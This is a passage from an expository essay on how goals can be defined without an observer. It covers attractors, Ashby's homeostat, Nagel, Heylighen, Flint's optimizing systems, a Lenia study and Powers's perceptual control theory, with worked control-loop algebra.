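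Samengo conjectured that a brain creates its self by making a compressed representation, much as it does when it ascribes agency to other things, but admitted to having no finished account of this. The difficulty is that representations seem to need a reader. Richards and von Glasersfeld quoted an early warning from Dennett that a theorist who calls something in the brain a "signal" or "message" takes out a "loan of intelligence", since something must then understand the message. They answered that no loan is necessary, because a neural current travels to a certain point in the network and has its effect there without anything having to read it.

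This is a good answer to the regress, but it weakens the view that observers ascribe goals. If a signal in the observer's brain can guide behaviour without anyone interpreting it, so can the voltage behind a thermostat's dial. Both would continue to do so unobserved, and the observer would decide only what to call them.

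## The view that goals are states a system settles into

Systems theorists who wanted to define goals without an observer looked to a system's dynamics, the rules by which its state changes over time. On their view, a system's goal is the state, or small set of states, that it reaches from many starting points and returns to after a disturbance. They count this as a goal even if the system has no internal representation of it and no observer ascribes it to the system.

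W. Ross Ashby, a British psychiatrist, did much to develop this idea. He began, as Maturana and Varela later did, by treating the organism as a purposeless machine. According to Di Paolo (2006), in *A framework for adaptive behaviour*, Ashby did this so that purposeful behaviour would have to be explained rather than assumed. But he still held that words like "purposeful" and "adaptive", though hard to define, refer to a real characteristic of behaviour and not just to an observer's description of it.

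### Attractors, basins and equifinality

Suppose that a single number x describes the state of a system, and that x changes at the rate

dx/dt = x − x³.

When x is 0.5, the rate is 0.5 − 0.125 = 0.375, so x rises. When x is 2, the rate is 2 − 8 = −6, so x falls. At x = 1 the rate is zero. x approaches 1 from every positive starting value and −1 from every negative one. If x starts at exactly 0, it stays there, but the slightest push sends it towards 1 or −1, so 0 is an unstable equilibrium.

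The values 1 and −1 are attractors, states towards which the system evolves. The basin of attraction of 1 is the set of starting states from which the system goes to 1, and it contains all the positive numbers. *Models and Framework for Adversarial Attacks on Complex Adaptive Systems* (2017) defines the basin boundary as the set of states that lie in no basin, which in this example is 0 alone. If a push takes x from 1 to 0.2, the system returns to 1, but if the push takes x to −0.2, the system goes to −1 and stays there. An attractor can also contain many states, like the cycle of a heart that returns to its rhythm after a missed beat.

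Ludwig von Bertalanffy, the Austrian biologist who founded general system theory, used the word equifinality for a system's ability to reach the same final state from different initial conditions. In sea urchins, one of his examples, a whole egg, half of a divided egg and two fused eggs can each develop into a normal larva. Some biologists had taken this as evidence of a non-physical life force. Von Bertalanffy replied that equifinality is normal in open systems, which exchange matter with their surroundings.

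A sealed flask and a leaking tank illustrate the difference. If substance A in the flask turns into substance B, and B turns back at the same rate, 10 grams of A will end as 5 grams of each and 20 grams will end as 10 of each, so the final amounts depend on the initial ones. The tank gains 10 litres a minute from a tap and loses a tenth of its water every minute through a hole. It settles at 100 litres, where 10 litres flow in and 10 flow out each minute, whether it starts empty or with 500 litres.

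The tank has no life force, but hardly anyone would say that it is trying to hold 100 litres. *Measures of Tipping Points, Robustness, and Path Dependence* (2008) proves that every system has at least one attractor in models where the present state determines the probability of each next state. A system with a finite number of states cannot keep entering new ones forever, so it must end up in some set of states that it never leaves. If having an attractor were enough for having a goal, every system that such models describe would have a goal.

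### What Ashby's homeostat did

Ashby (1952), in *Design for a Brain*, asked why behaviour usually changes for the better when an animal learns. A kitten that meets a fire for the first time may spit at it, stalk it or nearly walk into it. Later it sits where the fire warms it neither too much nor too little. Individual nerve cells cannot recognise a fire, and whether a cell's activity is correct depends on what the rest of the body is doing. For example, a tongue movement that is fine while the teeth are parting is a mistake while they are closing. Ashby therefore needed a machine whose parts would come to work together without anyone specifying what each should do.

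W. Ross Ashby built a machine called the homeostat in the 1940s. It had four connected units, each with a movable vane, and a push on one vane made all four swing back and forth. Each unit also sent electrical feedback to its own vane, at a setting determined by a random table (British Library, 2016). If the swinging didn't die away, the machine moved through the table until it found a combination of settings that brought the vanes to rest.

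The homeostat therefore corrected itself in two ways. It opposed small pushes immediately when it had a good combination of settings, and changed its own connections when the combination was bad. According to Principia Cybernetica Web's *Homeostat*, these changes continued in steps until the machine found a behaviour that kept a critical variable within limits. Ashby called such a system ultrastable. When an experimenter upset it, the machine searched for a while and then settled into an arrangement that nobody had designed. Goldstein, in *Principles of the self-organizing system*, attributes this search entirely to the random settings and not to any innate tendency to change.

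Ashby argued that most states of a system are not equilibria, so any system that goes to equilibrium moves from many states to few. In a passage reproduced in Principia Cybernetica Web's *Principle of Self-Organization*, he called this a selection "in the purely objective sense", because the system rejects some states by leaving them and retains another by sticking to it. *Design for a Brain* compares the process to natural selection. Successful organisms replace unsuccessful ones because the dead cannot breed, and stable arrangements of the nervous system similarly replace unstable ones because the unstable ones tend to destroy themselves.

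This was too general, because some chaotic systems without friction wander over almost all their possible states and never settle, as the statistician Cosma Shalizi points out in *W. Ross Ashby, 1903–1972*. Shalizi suggests replacing Ashby's "equilibrium" with "attractor", which repairs much of the theory but does not explain why a stable state should count as a goal. The homeostat's vanes also stop swinging if the power fails, and death is a very stable state for a kitten, but neither would ordinarily be called a goal.

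Ashby dealt with this by connecting "better" behaviour to survival. An organism can live only if certain essential variables stay within limits. Principia Cybernetica Web's *Goal-directedness* gives the example of human body temperature, which has to stay between roughly 35 and 40 degrees. But then the limits are what distinguish the goal from other stable states, and Ashby set the homeostat's limits himself, though natural selection may have set the kitten's.

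### Sommerhoff and Nagel on what makes a response fit

Gerd Sommerhoff, in *Analytical Biology* (1950), tried to define goal-directedness by how a response fits its circumstances. Suppose a small mammal loses 6 watts of heat on a mild day and produces 6, while on a cold day it loses 9 and produces 9. Its temperature stays the same on both days. It would overheat if it produced 9 watts on the mild day, and chill if it produced 6 on the cold day. The weather affects both heat loss and heat production in such a way that they match.

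Sommerhoff called this relation directive correlation. A response and a circumstance are directively correlated with respect to a later outcome if an earlier variable influences both and, across a range of its values, each value produces a response and a circumstance that together lead to the outcome. In the example, the earlier variable is the weather and the outcome is a steady temperature. The definition depends on what would have happened in other weather, so one day's observations are not enough to establish that an animal satisfies it. It also does not specify how the animal achieves the match.

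The American philosopher Ernest Nagel gave the view its best-known form in 1961. Bedau explains in *Goal-directed systems and the good* that Nagel's two signs of goal-directed behaviour are plasticity and persistence. Behaviour is plastic if the system can reach the goal by alternative paths or from different starting positions. It is persistent if, within limits, the system adjusts when something threatens to keep it from the goal. Mammals' blood, for example, stays about 90 per cent water. When the proportion rises after a drink, the kidneys remove water faster, and when it falls after sweating, the muscles release more water into the blood. In terms of attractors, a plastic system has a broad basin, and a persistent one returns to the attractor after a disturbance that leaves it inside the basin.

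### The marble in the bowl

A marble in a bowl is also plastic and persistent. It can reach the bottom from any side, and it returns there if flicked. The neurophysiologist Ralph Gerard was willing to accept such cases as purposeful. At a cybernetics symposium in the 1960s, he remarked that a drop of water sliding down a slight slope shows "all the manifestations of purposeful behavior". William Powers quoted the remark in 1992, in CSGnet's *Posts on Cybernetics and Systems Theory*, as proof that Gerard knew nothing about purpose.

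The drop is a weaker candidate than the marble. After a sideways nudge, it continues downhill from its new position and does not return to its old track. If friction limits its speed, it may recover that speed after a push, so anyone crediting the drop with a goal might have to say that the goal is a speed rather than a place.

Nagel thought that accepting all such cases would make the concept useless, since nearly every process would be goal-directed. He therefore added that the variables governing the behaviour must be independent, meaning that, within limits, any value of one is compatible with any value of the others at the same moment. When a pendulum bob weighing one newton is 30 degrees from vertical, the force drawing it back along its arc is half a newton, and the laws of mechanics allow no other. A kidney, by contrast, could remove water at many different rates whatever the blood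 contained, and a diseased kidney may well remove it at the wrong rate.

Bedau shows that it is hard to say which variables have to be independent. If any two independent variables are enough, a pendulum on a rubber band qualifies as goal-directed, because gravity and the temperature of the band both affect its swing. If there must be two independent restoring forces, a pendulum with a steel bob hanging over a magnet qualifies. Neither seems any more goal-directed than an ordinary pendulum. Requiring the restoring forces to be independent of the forces that deflect the system excludes the pendulums, but it also excludes a healthy kidney, because a kidney matches its output to the disturbance.

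In 1977 Nagel revised the condition to allow for a match that the system itself brings about. His example was the Watt governor, whose spinning, weighted arms spread as a steam engine speeds up and so reduce the supply of steam. If the governor is disconnected from the engine, its arms can have any spread at any engine speed. Bedau answered that the marble passes this test too. Smashing the bowl removes the balance of forces on the marble, so that balance also depended on how the system was put together.

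Nagel's condition distinguishes a governor from a bowl, but whether a system meets it depends on which parts an investigator treats as fixed. After disconnecting the governor, an engineer can set the steam valve by hand to any opening at any speed, so the correction is a separate quantity that could have been wrong. Breaking the bowl leaves no correction to set. But if the marble rolled on a rubber sheet, someone could keep reshaping the sheet to give any slope at any position, and the slope would then be a separate quantity too. The difference between the governor and the bowl reappears in the comparison of a spring with a servomechanism, a powered device that corrects its own position.

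Bedau doubted that any such condition would succeed. If one pendulum hung from another and the traffic on the Golden Gate Bridge controlled the length of the rubber band, the system would be very complicated but would have no goal. Bedau proposed that the marble has no goal because what it does benefits no one and nothing. This idea leads towards accounts based on an organism's own upkeep.

### Heylighen's requirement of energy

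In *The Meaning and Origin of Goal-Directedness*, the Belgian cyberneticist Francis Heylighen also interprets a goal as an attractor, but specifically a far-from-equilibrium one, which is a state the system returns to but can hold only with a continuing supply of energy. A room at 20 degrees in winter is an example, because it cools to the outdoor temperature if the furnace runs out of fuel. The marble, by contrast, needs no energy to stay at the bottom of the bowl. Heylighen argues that this interpretation accounts for equifinality, plasticity, persistence and negative feedback together, because a system that remains within its basin automatically compensates for whatever pushes it off course.

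In *Goal Directedness, Chemical Organizations, and Cybernetic Mechanisms*, Busseniers, Veloz and Heylighen (2021) contrast a leaf, which goes wherever the wind blows, with a sailing boat, which can use the same wind to zigzag against it. They also try to explain how the first goal-directed systems arose, using self-maintaining networks of chemical reactions as an abstract model. In one example, substance a turns into b, b turns into c, and c turns back into b. Nothing produces a, so it runs out, leaving a smaller network in which b and c continue to replace each other.

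The energy condition excludes the marble but not the tank under the running tap. The tank drains if someone turns the tap off, so its 100-litre level is an attractor that needs a continuing supply. A candle flame and the whirlpool over a bath's plughole also need one. Heylighen could reply that a goal-directed system must actively intervene, as Principia Cybernetica Web puts it, and the tank does not. But water leaves the tank faster when the level is high, and it is difficult to explain why this is not an intervention without mentioning a mechanism that senses the level. Busseniers and colleagues instead require that the system's direction "is chosen, or appears to be chosen, by the system". This wording reintroduces an observer, because a direction can only appear to be chosen if there is someone to whom it appears that way.

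Mild weather also raises a difficulty. If it is 20 degrees outdoors, a room with a thermostat stays at 20 without using any fuel, but it would be strange to say that the thermostat then has no goal. It seems right to answer that it still has one because it *would* turn on the furnace if the room cooled. In that case, having a goal depends on how the device would respond, and fuel consumption is only a sign of this.

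### Flint's optimizing systems

*The ground of optimization* (2020), an essay by the AI safety researcher Alex Flint, defines an optimizing system as one that tends to evolve towards a small set of target configurations from anywhere in a larger basin, and continues to do so despite perturbations. This definition includes a marble settling at the bottom of a bowl. It applies to the system as a whole, with no separate agent. If builders, bricks, food and a blueprint are sealed in a chamber, the contents tend to turn into a house, and if someone removes a wall, the builders will put up another. It makes no sense to ask which part of a tree does the optimizing, since a stump can regrow and the DNA does nothing without the rest of the cell.

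Flint's definition excludes systems that don't recover from disturbances. If someone moves one of the balls rolling on a billiard table, they all come to rest in different places. A satellite nudged into a new orbit stays there. A bottle cap keeps water molecules in a bottle, but a molecule outside has no tendency to go back in. The marble does return, so Flint counts it as an optimizing system, but a weak one, because a barrier can stop it. A robot whose task is to get the marble to the bottom would lift it over the barrier. On this account, marbles and robots differ in how many kinds of disturbance they can overcome, and there is no sharp line between them.

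They also differ in what Flint calls retargetability. A tiny change to the robot's memory can make it take the marble somewhere else, but no tiny change to the valley will redirect the marble. This contrast anticipates the view that a goal is a reference signal, but the definition does not require a system to be retargetable.

Flint's simplest example is a computer program that finds the square root of two. It starts from a guess x and repeatedly moves x downhill on the curve (x² − 2)², which touches zero at 1.414 and −1.414. Flint reports that the program will still arrive at 1.414 if someone overwrites the guess with any value while it is running, but this is true only of some values. If the new value is −1, the program settles on the negative root. If it is 0, the program stops at once because the curve is level there, and if it is 1,000, the steps overshoot by more and more. Apart from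 this overshooting, the program behaves like the equation x − x³, with two attractors and a boundary between them. The mistake does not damage the definition, but it shows that investigators have to find out how far a basin extends.

### A simulated creature without an energy supply

*Agnosiophobia in a virtual agent* (Cool, Hartl and colleagues, 2026) examines a case that separates these accounts. Lenia is a computer simulation on a grid of cells, each with a value between 0 and 1. At every step, a fixed rule raises or lowers each cell's value according to a weighted average of the cells around it. Some starting patterns form compact shapes that keep their form as they glide across the grid. Researchers call these shapes creatures.

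Cool and colleagues blanked out regions of the grid, so that nearby cells calculated their averages without them. They placed each of four creatures at the centre of ten such environments, facing in each of 360 directions. The program contains no instruction to avoid anything, but three of the creatures tended to turn away from the blank regions or slide along their edges, while the fourth died when it met one.

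To explain this, Cool and colleagues blanked out a three-by-three patch of cells at each point of each creature's body in turn. Some patches barely disturbed the creature, which soon recovered and travelled on in nearly the same direction. Large turns happened only when the creature became badly distorted and took a long time to recover. They call this partial equifinality, because the creature returns to the same shape but not necessarily to the same heading. The rule works the same way in every direction, so the creature is just as stable after it has turned. They point out that the turn could as easily have been towards the danger as away from it, which makes the avoidance a fortunate side effect of how these shapes recover.

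The creatures meet many of the usual criteria for goal-directedness, and their apparent goal is to preserve their shape. But Lenia has no explicit energy variable, so Heylighen's account excludes them. Cool and colleagues see this as a reason to doubt the energy condition. They suggest that the geometry of a system's attractors and basins might be enough to measure goal-directedness, on a single scale that includes marbles, Lenia creatures and people, but they leave the question open. Their evidence comes from only four creatures, which they chose for their stability, and one kind of disturbance.

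Heylighen could answer that Lenia's creatures meet the energy condition because they vanish if the computer running them is unplugged. A simulated marble in a simulated bowl would vanish too, so applying the condition to the computer admits the marble. Applying it to the simulated world instead excludes the creatures.

The three repairs therefore classify the same systems differently:

| System | Is the correction independent of the deviation, apart from the system's own connections? | Does the state need continuing energy? | Is there a small target in a broad basin? |
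|---|---|---|---|
| Marble in a bowl | No, on Nagel's reading | No | Yes, but weakly |
| Tank under a running tap | No | Yes | Yes, but weakly |
| Room with a thermostat in winter | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Lenia creature | Unclear | Not within the simulation | Yes |

It is unclear whether Lenia meets Nagel's condition, because the update rule is Lenia's only law and also produces every correction. Nagel's condition is the only one that excludes both the marble and the tank, but it does so based on a system's parts and how they are connected, so it is not a definition in terms of dynamics alone.

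### How small, for how long, and against what?

None of these definitions specifies how small the target has to be. Flint excludes the universe as a whole because it is moving towards its most disordered states, which make up almost all of its possible states, but adds that it could instead be called an extremely weak optimizing system. For a marble in a bowl with a radius of 10 centimetres, the size of the target depends on what counts as the bottom. Seen from above, the region within 1 centimetre of the lowest point takes up 1 per cent of the bowl's area, and the region within 1 millimetre takes up 0.01 per cent. If only the exact lowest point counts, the target has no area, and no system could have a smaller one.

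Cool and colleagues had to decide which patterns counted as the same creature. They took 5,400 snapshots of each undisturbed creature, calculated a typical one, and counted a pattern as the same creature if it differed from the typical one by no more than the most unusual snapshot did. To measure the difference, they sorted the cells' values by size and compared them, ignoring where the cells were. This reliably separated living creatures from dead and exploded ones, but a creature with its cells rearranged would still pass as intact.

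Definitions also vary in how long the system must stay in its goal state. *Laws, Causation and Dynamics at Different Levels* (2014) proposes that an individual who reaches a goal remains there for ever, which makes goals attractors. This hardly fits a goal such as crossing a road. Barandiaran and Rama, in *Sensorimotor teleology and goal-directedness*, avoid the problem by treating goals as transient attractors, although they derive the standard of success from the organism's self-maintenance. Because every thermostat and tree eventually decays, Flint suggests specifying a period within which the system must approach its target.

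Chance events make the boundary of an attractor uncertain as well. As Heylighen acknowledged in *Cybernetic Principles of Aging and Rejuvenation* (2014), an external event can always push such a system out, so in general it has no strict attractors. He recommended measuring how attractive a region is by taking the probability that the system will enter it and subtracting the probability that it will leave. This measure applies to any region, but it sets no threshold above which a region counts as a goal. *Defining optimization* observes that people are interested in optimization when it is surprising or impressive. That may be why the marble seems such a poor example, though what surprises people depends on what they already know.

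### How much of the observer remains

The view succeeds best in the existence sense. A marble would roll to the bottom of a bowl even on an uninhabited planet. Bedau similarly argues that there are probably organisms nobody will ever discover, and that it would be odd if they had no goals for that reason. Someone might still object that only the attractor exists without observers, and that calling it a goal is up to us. Nagel and Heylighen added their conditions partly so that calling an attractor a goal would be more than a choice of words.

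In the agreement sense, investigators who start with the same variables, tolerance and period of time will get the same result. They may not be able to check it completely, since a Lenia grid has far too many possible states to test one by one, but they can compare samples. Even when they agree on the attractor, they cannot always tell what the goal is. Taylor's torpedo is still a problem because it falls silent as it hits the ship, and the dynamics do not single out either feature of that end state as the goal.

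The view is weakest in the description sense. The Cybernetics Society quotes Ashby's remark that a system is a group of variables isolated enough to hold steady while we discuss it, which makes the observers part of the definition. As Samengo showed, states that converge in a rough description remain distinct in a complete one. The marble's attractor therefore disappears if the description includes every molecule that its friction warms.

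*Goals as Emergent Autopoietic Processes* (2021) tries to derive a system's boundary from the dynamics. It starts with a network of reactions, without assuming that any part of it is a system, and then counts the parts that maintain themselves as systems. But an investigator still has to list the relevant substances and reactions. In a network where a turns into b, b into c, and c back into b, the self-maintaining part consists of b and c. If the investigator leaves out the reaction from c to b, both a and b run out and only c remains.

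## The view that goals are reference signals inside the system

William Powers, an American engineer trained in physics, thought that a goal is a physical signal inside an organism in the present. Cruise control works this way. When the driver presses the "set" button at 65 miles an hour, the device stores an electrical signal for that speed. As in the thermostat, a circuit compares this with a signal from a sensor and acts to reduce the difference. If the car slows to 62 on a hill, its return to 65 is still in the future, but the signal for 65 is already in the circuit and affects the throttle. *A Psychological Perspective on Purpose*, a chapter of The Things We Do, uses this example to explain how a system can pursue a goal without influence from the future. The system doesn't need an observer either, because the throttle would open on the hill whether or not anyone described it.

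Powers built a theory of behaviour, perceptual control theory, on this idea and published a first version with two colleagues in 1960. According to the theory, organisms act to keep their perceptions near internal reference values. A "perception" is any signal that a sensor produces, so it need not be conscious, and even a thermostat has one.

### Why an organism can control only what it senses

Powers (1978), in *Quantitative Analysis of Purposive Systems*, argued that a natural control system can work only to control its own inputs, and wrote that an animal's behaviour is "not a show put on for the benefit of an observer". The owner of the thermostat with a reading lamp beside its sensor cares about the temperature of the rest of the room, but that temperature can affect the thermostat only through the sensor. Likewise, a consequence of an animal's actions cannot guide what the animal does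 next unless it somehow reaches the animal's senses.

Engineers can usually ignore this point, because they design a device so that the quantity it senses closely follows the quantity the customer cares about. They call the quantity the customer cares about the "output" and the customer's setting the "input". A diagram in Wiener's *Cybernetics* used these labels, with the input arrow entering on the left and the output arrow leaving on the right. Powers thought this diagram had misled a generation of psychologists, who naturally took the input to be a stimulus and the output to be behaviour. The "input" is actually the reference signal, and the senses belong on the feedback path. Any effects of the output that don't return to the system are only side effects for that system.

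In *The Dispute Over Control Theory*, Powers (1993) redrew the diagram with the organism above a horizontal line and its environment below. The reference signal comes from higher up inside the organism, and the environment affects the organism only through its sensors. A stimulus is then a disturbance to something the organism's actions are already influencing.

Powers found the same confusion in experiments on tracking, in which a person uses a lever to keep a pointer on a mark, much as a pilot keeps the artificial horizon level. Experimenters call the distance between the pointer and the mark the "error". But a pilot who wants to descend keeps the horizon above the centre on purpose, and has made no error. If a subject likewise chooses to keep the pointer off the mark, the experimenter can only stop and persuade the subject to aim at it. Once the subject agrees, the two have the same goal,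 and the experimenter can analyse the results without mentioning that the subject has one. Powers therefore accepted that observers put their own purposes into descriptions of behaviour, as von Foerster and others held, but he considered this a mistake they could correct.

Powers's theory also answers Taylor's problem of the torpedo that falls silent when it hits a ship. Suppose the torpedo steers by the sound of the ship's engines. Its circuit compares the direction of the sound with straight ahead, so its goal is to keep the sound straight ahead. Silence is not its goal, because nothing in the circuit compares the torpedo's own noise with silence. Hitting the ship is not its goal either, because it has no sensor for that. The designers wanted it to hit the ship, and achieved this by giving it a different goal. Taylor's prospector is also less of a problem for Powers than for the 1943 definition.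 A prospector can have a reference signal for the sight of gold in the pan, and keep digging because nothing matches it, even if the hill contains no gold.

### The algebra of a control loop

Suppose that an unheated room is always at the outdoor temperature, d, and that a heater makes it o degrees warmer. The temperature of the room, p, is then

p = o + d.

This heater can run at any strength, unlike a furnace that is only on or off. It supplies G degrees of warming for each degree by which the room falls short of the reference value, r:

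o = G(r − p).

G is the loop gain. The temperature depends on the heater and the heater depends on the temperature, so both equations have to hold at once. Substituting the second into the first gives p = G(r − p) + d, or p + Gp = Gr + d, and therefore

p = (Gr + d)/(1 + G).

If the reference is 20 degrees, the gain is 100 and the outdoor temperature is 0 degrees, the room settles at 2,000/101, or 19.80 degrees. If the outdoor temperature falls to −5, the room settles at 1,995/101, or 19.75 degrees. The heater's contribution, p − d, rises from 19.80 to 24.75 degrees, which offsets 4.95 degrees of the 5-degree drop outdoors. With a gain of 1, it would offset only 2.5 degrees.

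| Loop gain | Outdoor temperature | Room temperature | Warming from the heater |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0 | 19.80 | 19.80 |
| 100 | −5 | 19.75 | 24.75 |
| 1 | 0 | 10.00 | 10.00 |
| 1 | −5 | 7.50 | 12.50 |

The room stays slightly below 20 degrees because the heater runs only when there is an error. At a gain of 100, an error of about 0.2 degrees produces nearly 20 degrees of warming.

The heater's output settles at G(r − d)/(1 + G), which is close to r − d when the gain is high. Richard Marken, a psychologist who worked on Powers's theory, gave a different approximation in a message on CSGnet, a mailing list for control theorists. His formula multiplies the reference value by the gain before subtracting the disturbance, so the heater in this example would have to warm the room by 2,005 degrees. But he was right that the perception comes to match the reference signal.

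These equations describe where the loop settles. Powers pointed out that a step-by-step calculation can make it seem that the loop never settles, if the calculation ignores the time that any real output takes to change. In such a calculation, a room that is 20 degrees too cold gets 2,000 degrees of warming. It is then 1,980 degrees too hot, so the heater has to cool it by 198,000 degrees, and so on. If the heater instead moves only 1/101 of the way towards its new setting at each step, it goes from 0 to 19.80 degrees in one step and stays there. It also settles, though more slowly, with any other fraction below 2/101. Above 2/101 it overshoots more and more widely, like the machine that Rosenblueth and colleagues compared to a patient with cerebellar disease.

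Loop gain also helps answer Glanville's suggestion that the boiler controls the thermostat's switch as much as the switch controls the boiler. In *Living Control Systems*, Powers argued that organisms control their environments, and not the reverse, because organisms greatly amplify the differences they sense while environments usually amplify nothing. In the example with a gain of 100, raising the reference value by 5 degrees warms the room by 4.95 degrees, but a rise of 5 degrees outdoors warms it by only 0.05. The reference value therefore determines the room's temperature almost by itself, although the heater's output depends equally on the reference value and the weather.

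With a gain of 1, the reference value and the weather affect the room equally, so it would be odd to say that the heater controls the temperature. Principia Cybernetica's *Powers' Definition of Control* therefore treats control as a matter of degree. This complicates the claim that a goal is a reference signal. A weak heater may contain the same signal as a powerful one, but the signal has much less effect on the room's temperature. Powers could say that both heaters have the goal but only the powerful one achieves it well.

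### The behavioural illusion

When the gain is high, an animal's response to a disturbance may reveal very little about the animal. Powers called this the behavioural illusion. One of his examples is a rat that gets food by pressing a lever. Suppose the rat acts to keep its supply at two pellets a minute. If the lever delivers a pellet for every 10 presses, the rat will press 20 times a minute. If the experimenter raises this to 20 presses, the rat will press 40 times a minute. The rate doubles because each pellet now takes twice as many presses, but an onlooker might conclude that scarcer rewards stimulate rats to work harder, and look for the reason in the rat's brain.

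The same reasoning predicts that the rat will press less if the experimenter also gives it free food. With one free pellet a minute, the rat has to earn only one more, so it presses 20 times. With two free pellets, it stops. Powers reported that this agreed with earlier experiments, in which free food reduced pressing. He expected the simple proportion between presses and pellets to fail on extreme schedules, where the effort of pressing would itself become a disturbance.

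Powers's other example is a bird whose eyes are fixed in its head. When a bug moves 30 degrees to the left, the bird turns its head 30 degrees to the left. The angles match exactly because of geometry, since turning the head by one degree shifts the bug's image on the retina just as far as a one-degree movement of the bug. Any bird that keeps the image still has to turn its head by the same amount, whatever its nerves and muscles are like. It can look as if the bird's nervous system contains an exact rule for converting the bug's position into muscle contractions, but if the bird follows the bug perfectly, the image never moves on the retina, so there is no changing stimulus for the rule to convert.

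Powers also demonstrated the illusion in people. Each subject watched a bar of light on a screen and tried to hold it level with a row of dots by moving a stick. The bar's position was the sum of the stick's position and a disturbance that a computer varied at random. Subjects could see the bar but could not see the disturbance separately. Practised subjects kept the bar within about 2 per cent of the screen's range, and they moved the stick in almost a mirror image of the disturbance.

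He then reprogrammed the computer so that the stick was three times as effective near the edges of the screen as at the centre. The graph of hand position against disturbance changed from a straight line to the curve that the new program required. Most subjects noticed no difference and controlled the bar just as well. In a more extreme version, the stick worked backwards near the centre. A few people complained that it was broken, but they learned to skip quickly across that region, and elsewhere their movements again followed the curve Powers had calculated. An experimenter who did not know about the program might have mistaken either curve for a law of human behaviour.

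The illusion is strong only when the gain is high. In the heated room, doubling the gain from 100 to 200 changes the heater's response to a 5-degree fall outdoors from 4.95 degrees to 4.98, which an investigator could easily miss. Doubling it from 1 to 2 changes the response from 2.5 degrees to 3.3, so an investigator can learn something about how a weak control system works from its responses. Powers estimated a gain of at least 30 for his subjects. But they were practised people doing a task designed to require control, and he warned against assuming that every example of behaviour involves a control system. His conclusion that the basis of experimental psychology breaks down therefore applies only where there is good evidence of a high-gain loop.

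In 1943, Rosenblueth and colleagues proposed studying how an object's output relates to its input, but this method can mislead where there is such a loop. In Powers's experiments, the correlation between the disturbance and the subject's hand was usually above 0.99, while the correlation between the bar and the hand was usually below 0.1. Yet the bar was the subject's only source of information about the disturbance. An investigator who used correlations to find the cause of the hand's movements would therefore rule out the bar, which the subject was watching and controlling.

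The experiments also count against Marken's claim on CSGnet that nobody can control a living organism from outside. The computer's disturbance determined each subject's hand movements almost exactly, but it could not determine the position of the bar. When Powers asked people to hold the bar somewhere other than level with the dots, they chose a position and kept the bar there just as well. The equipment was the same, so something in the subjects must have changed. This is good evidence that people can alter their own reference states, although the experiment did not locate a signal in anyone's brain.

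### Who sets the reference signals?

Powers claims that the reference signals of living things come from inside them. The Things We Do explains this by comparing cruise control with a human driver. A driver can change the speed of a car with cruise control by pressing a button, but a passenger has no such button for changing what the driver does. The passenger can influence the driver only through the driver's senses, for example by asking the driver to slow down, and the driver may speed up to annoy the passenger.

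Powers proposed that reference signals come from other control systems. Suppose a driver wants to stay 50 metres behind a lorry. One system compares the gap the driver sees with a reference value of 50 metres. Its output becomes the reference signal for a lower system, which controls speed by moving the driver's foot on the pedal. If the lorry slows and the gap shrinks to 45 metres, the higher system lowers the reference speed from 65 miles an hour to 60, and the lower system eases off the pedal. If the car meets a headwind, the lower system presses the pedal harder, and the gap hardly changes.

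Powers described a similar hierarchy for reaching to touch something. At the lowest level, nerve cells in the spinal cord compare the force in a muscle with a reference force. A second system controls the length of the muscle by adjusting that reference force. A visual system adjusts the reference lengths of many muscles to control the distance the person sees between finger and target. The reference distance for touching the target is zero. If it were five centimetres, the same system would hold the finger five centimetres away.

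In such a hierarchy, looking a level up shows why someone is doing something, and looking a level down shows how. In an example from The Things We Do, Mr Smith walks down the street to buy a newspaper because he wants to check share prices, and he checks them because he is saving for his retirement. To buy the newspaper, he has to reach the shop, take a copy from the shelf and put money on the counter. He also wears out his shoes, but if he has no reference signal for that, it is just a side effect.

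The evidence is much better for the lower levels than for the higher ones. Powers reported that a computer simulation of pointing, with realistic muscles, moved realistically, but he called a working model of many levels "a distant prospect". The Things We Do reports that he proposed eleven levels for humans. It describes a mother in San Francisco who flies to New York to visit her sick son, and explains that she is controlling her perception of herself as a good mother. One could tell a story like this about almost any action, but it would be much harder to find the signal, or even to show that she controls this perception by disturbing it.

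Fever is better evidence that a body can change its own reference values. When a fever begins, people shiver and feel cold even though they are already warmer than usual. When it breaks, they feel hot and sweat until they have cooled to their normal temperature. This makes sense if the reference temperature rises at the start of the fever and falls at the end. An infected desert iguana, which cannot warm itself internally, moves closer to a lamp. Outside events such as infection can therefore affect reference values, so Powers's claim must be only that outsiders cannot set them directly, as they could by turning a dial.

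The hierarchy also suggests how a thermostat's goal is related to its owner's. The owner adjusts the thermostat's reference signal to feel warm, just as a higher control system adjusts the reference signal of a lower one. The owner's goal is to feel warm and the thermostat's is to keep its sensor at 20 degrees, so there is no need to decide which of them really has the goal. This requires accepting that a device can have its own goal even though someone else chose it. Powers accepted this, since he regarded purpose as inherent in the organisation of any control system.

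If each system gets its reference signal from the one above, the highest systems must get theirs in some other way. In a 1987 essay, Powers answered that some reference signals are inborn, and called these intrinsic reference signals. He thought they determine, for example, the acidity of the blood, the temperature of the brainstem and the amount of lactic acid in the muscles. More tentatively, he suggested that others determine the terms in which people judge things pleasant or painful, beautiful or ugly. People acquire their other control systems through experience, to serve these inborn standards. An earlier essay in the same collection describes this as a process of variation, in which people keep the changes that prove useful.

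This answer avoids an endless series of higher systems, but then reference signals cannot explain everything about goals. No further signal explains why the body keeps its blood at one acidity and not another. Natural selection is the obvious explanation, since animals with a very different setting would have died. Powers's account of learning is close to Ashby's account of the homeostat, which changed its connections until a critical variable was back within limits. Powers did not explain in any detail how standards for blood and muscles lead someone to want to be a good mother or retire comfortably. In 1993 he left it to future work to explain how new control systems are created.

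### The 1994 dispute with systems theorists

In February 1994, members of CSGnet began arguing about whether systems theory had anything to offer control theory. Marken had just seen *Mindwalk*, a film in which a physicist explains systems theory. He complained that systems theorists offered self-organisation as a model when it was only a phenomenon. Saying that a pattern appears because a system organises itself is like saying that opium makes people sleepy because it has a sleep-inducing power. A model specifies a system's parts and how they affect one another, so that someone can calculate what the whole system will do. Powers had made a similar point about words such as "self-controlling". They suggest that a system acts on itself, but anyone who tries to model such a system finds one system acting on another.

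Marken's complaint is fair when someone gives the word "self-organisation" as the whole explanation. It doesn't apply to the homeostat, which Ashby specified in enough detail to build, or to an equation such as dx/dt = x − x³, which predicts where a system will settle from any starting value. Both are models in Marken's sense, whether or not the states they settle into are goals.

Mary Powers, William's wife, thought von Bertalanffy had misunderstood control theory and so had persuaded many people that it was unimportant. In a 1967 book, he described a feedback system as a receptor that sends messages through a centre to an effector, with a loop back to the receptor. He called this the stimulus-response scheme with a feedback loop added. He also thought such systems were closed and so could not account for growth and development. Mary Powers objected that he was confused about where the reference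 signal belonged.

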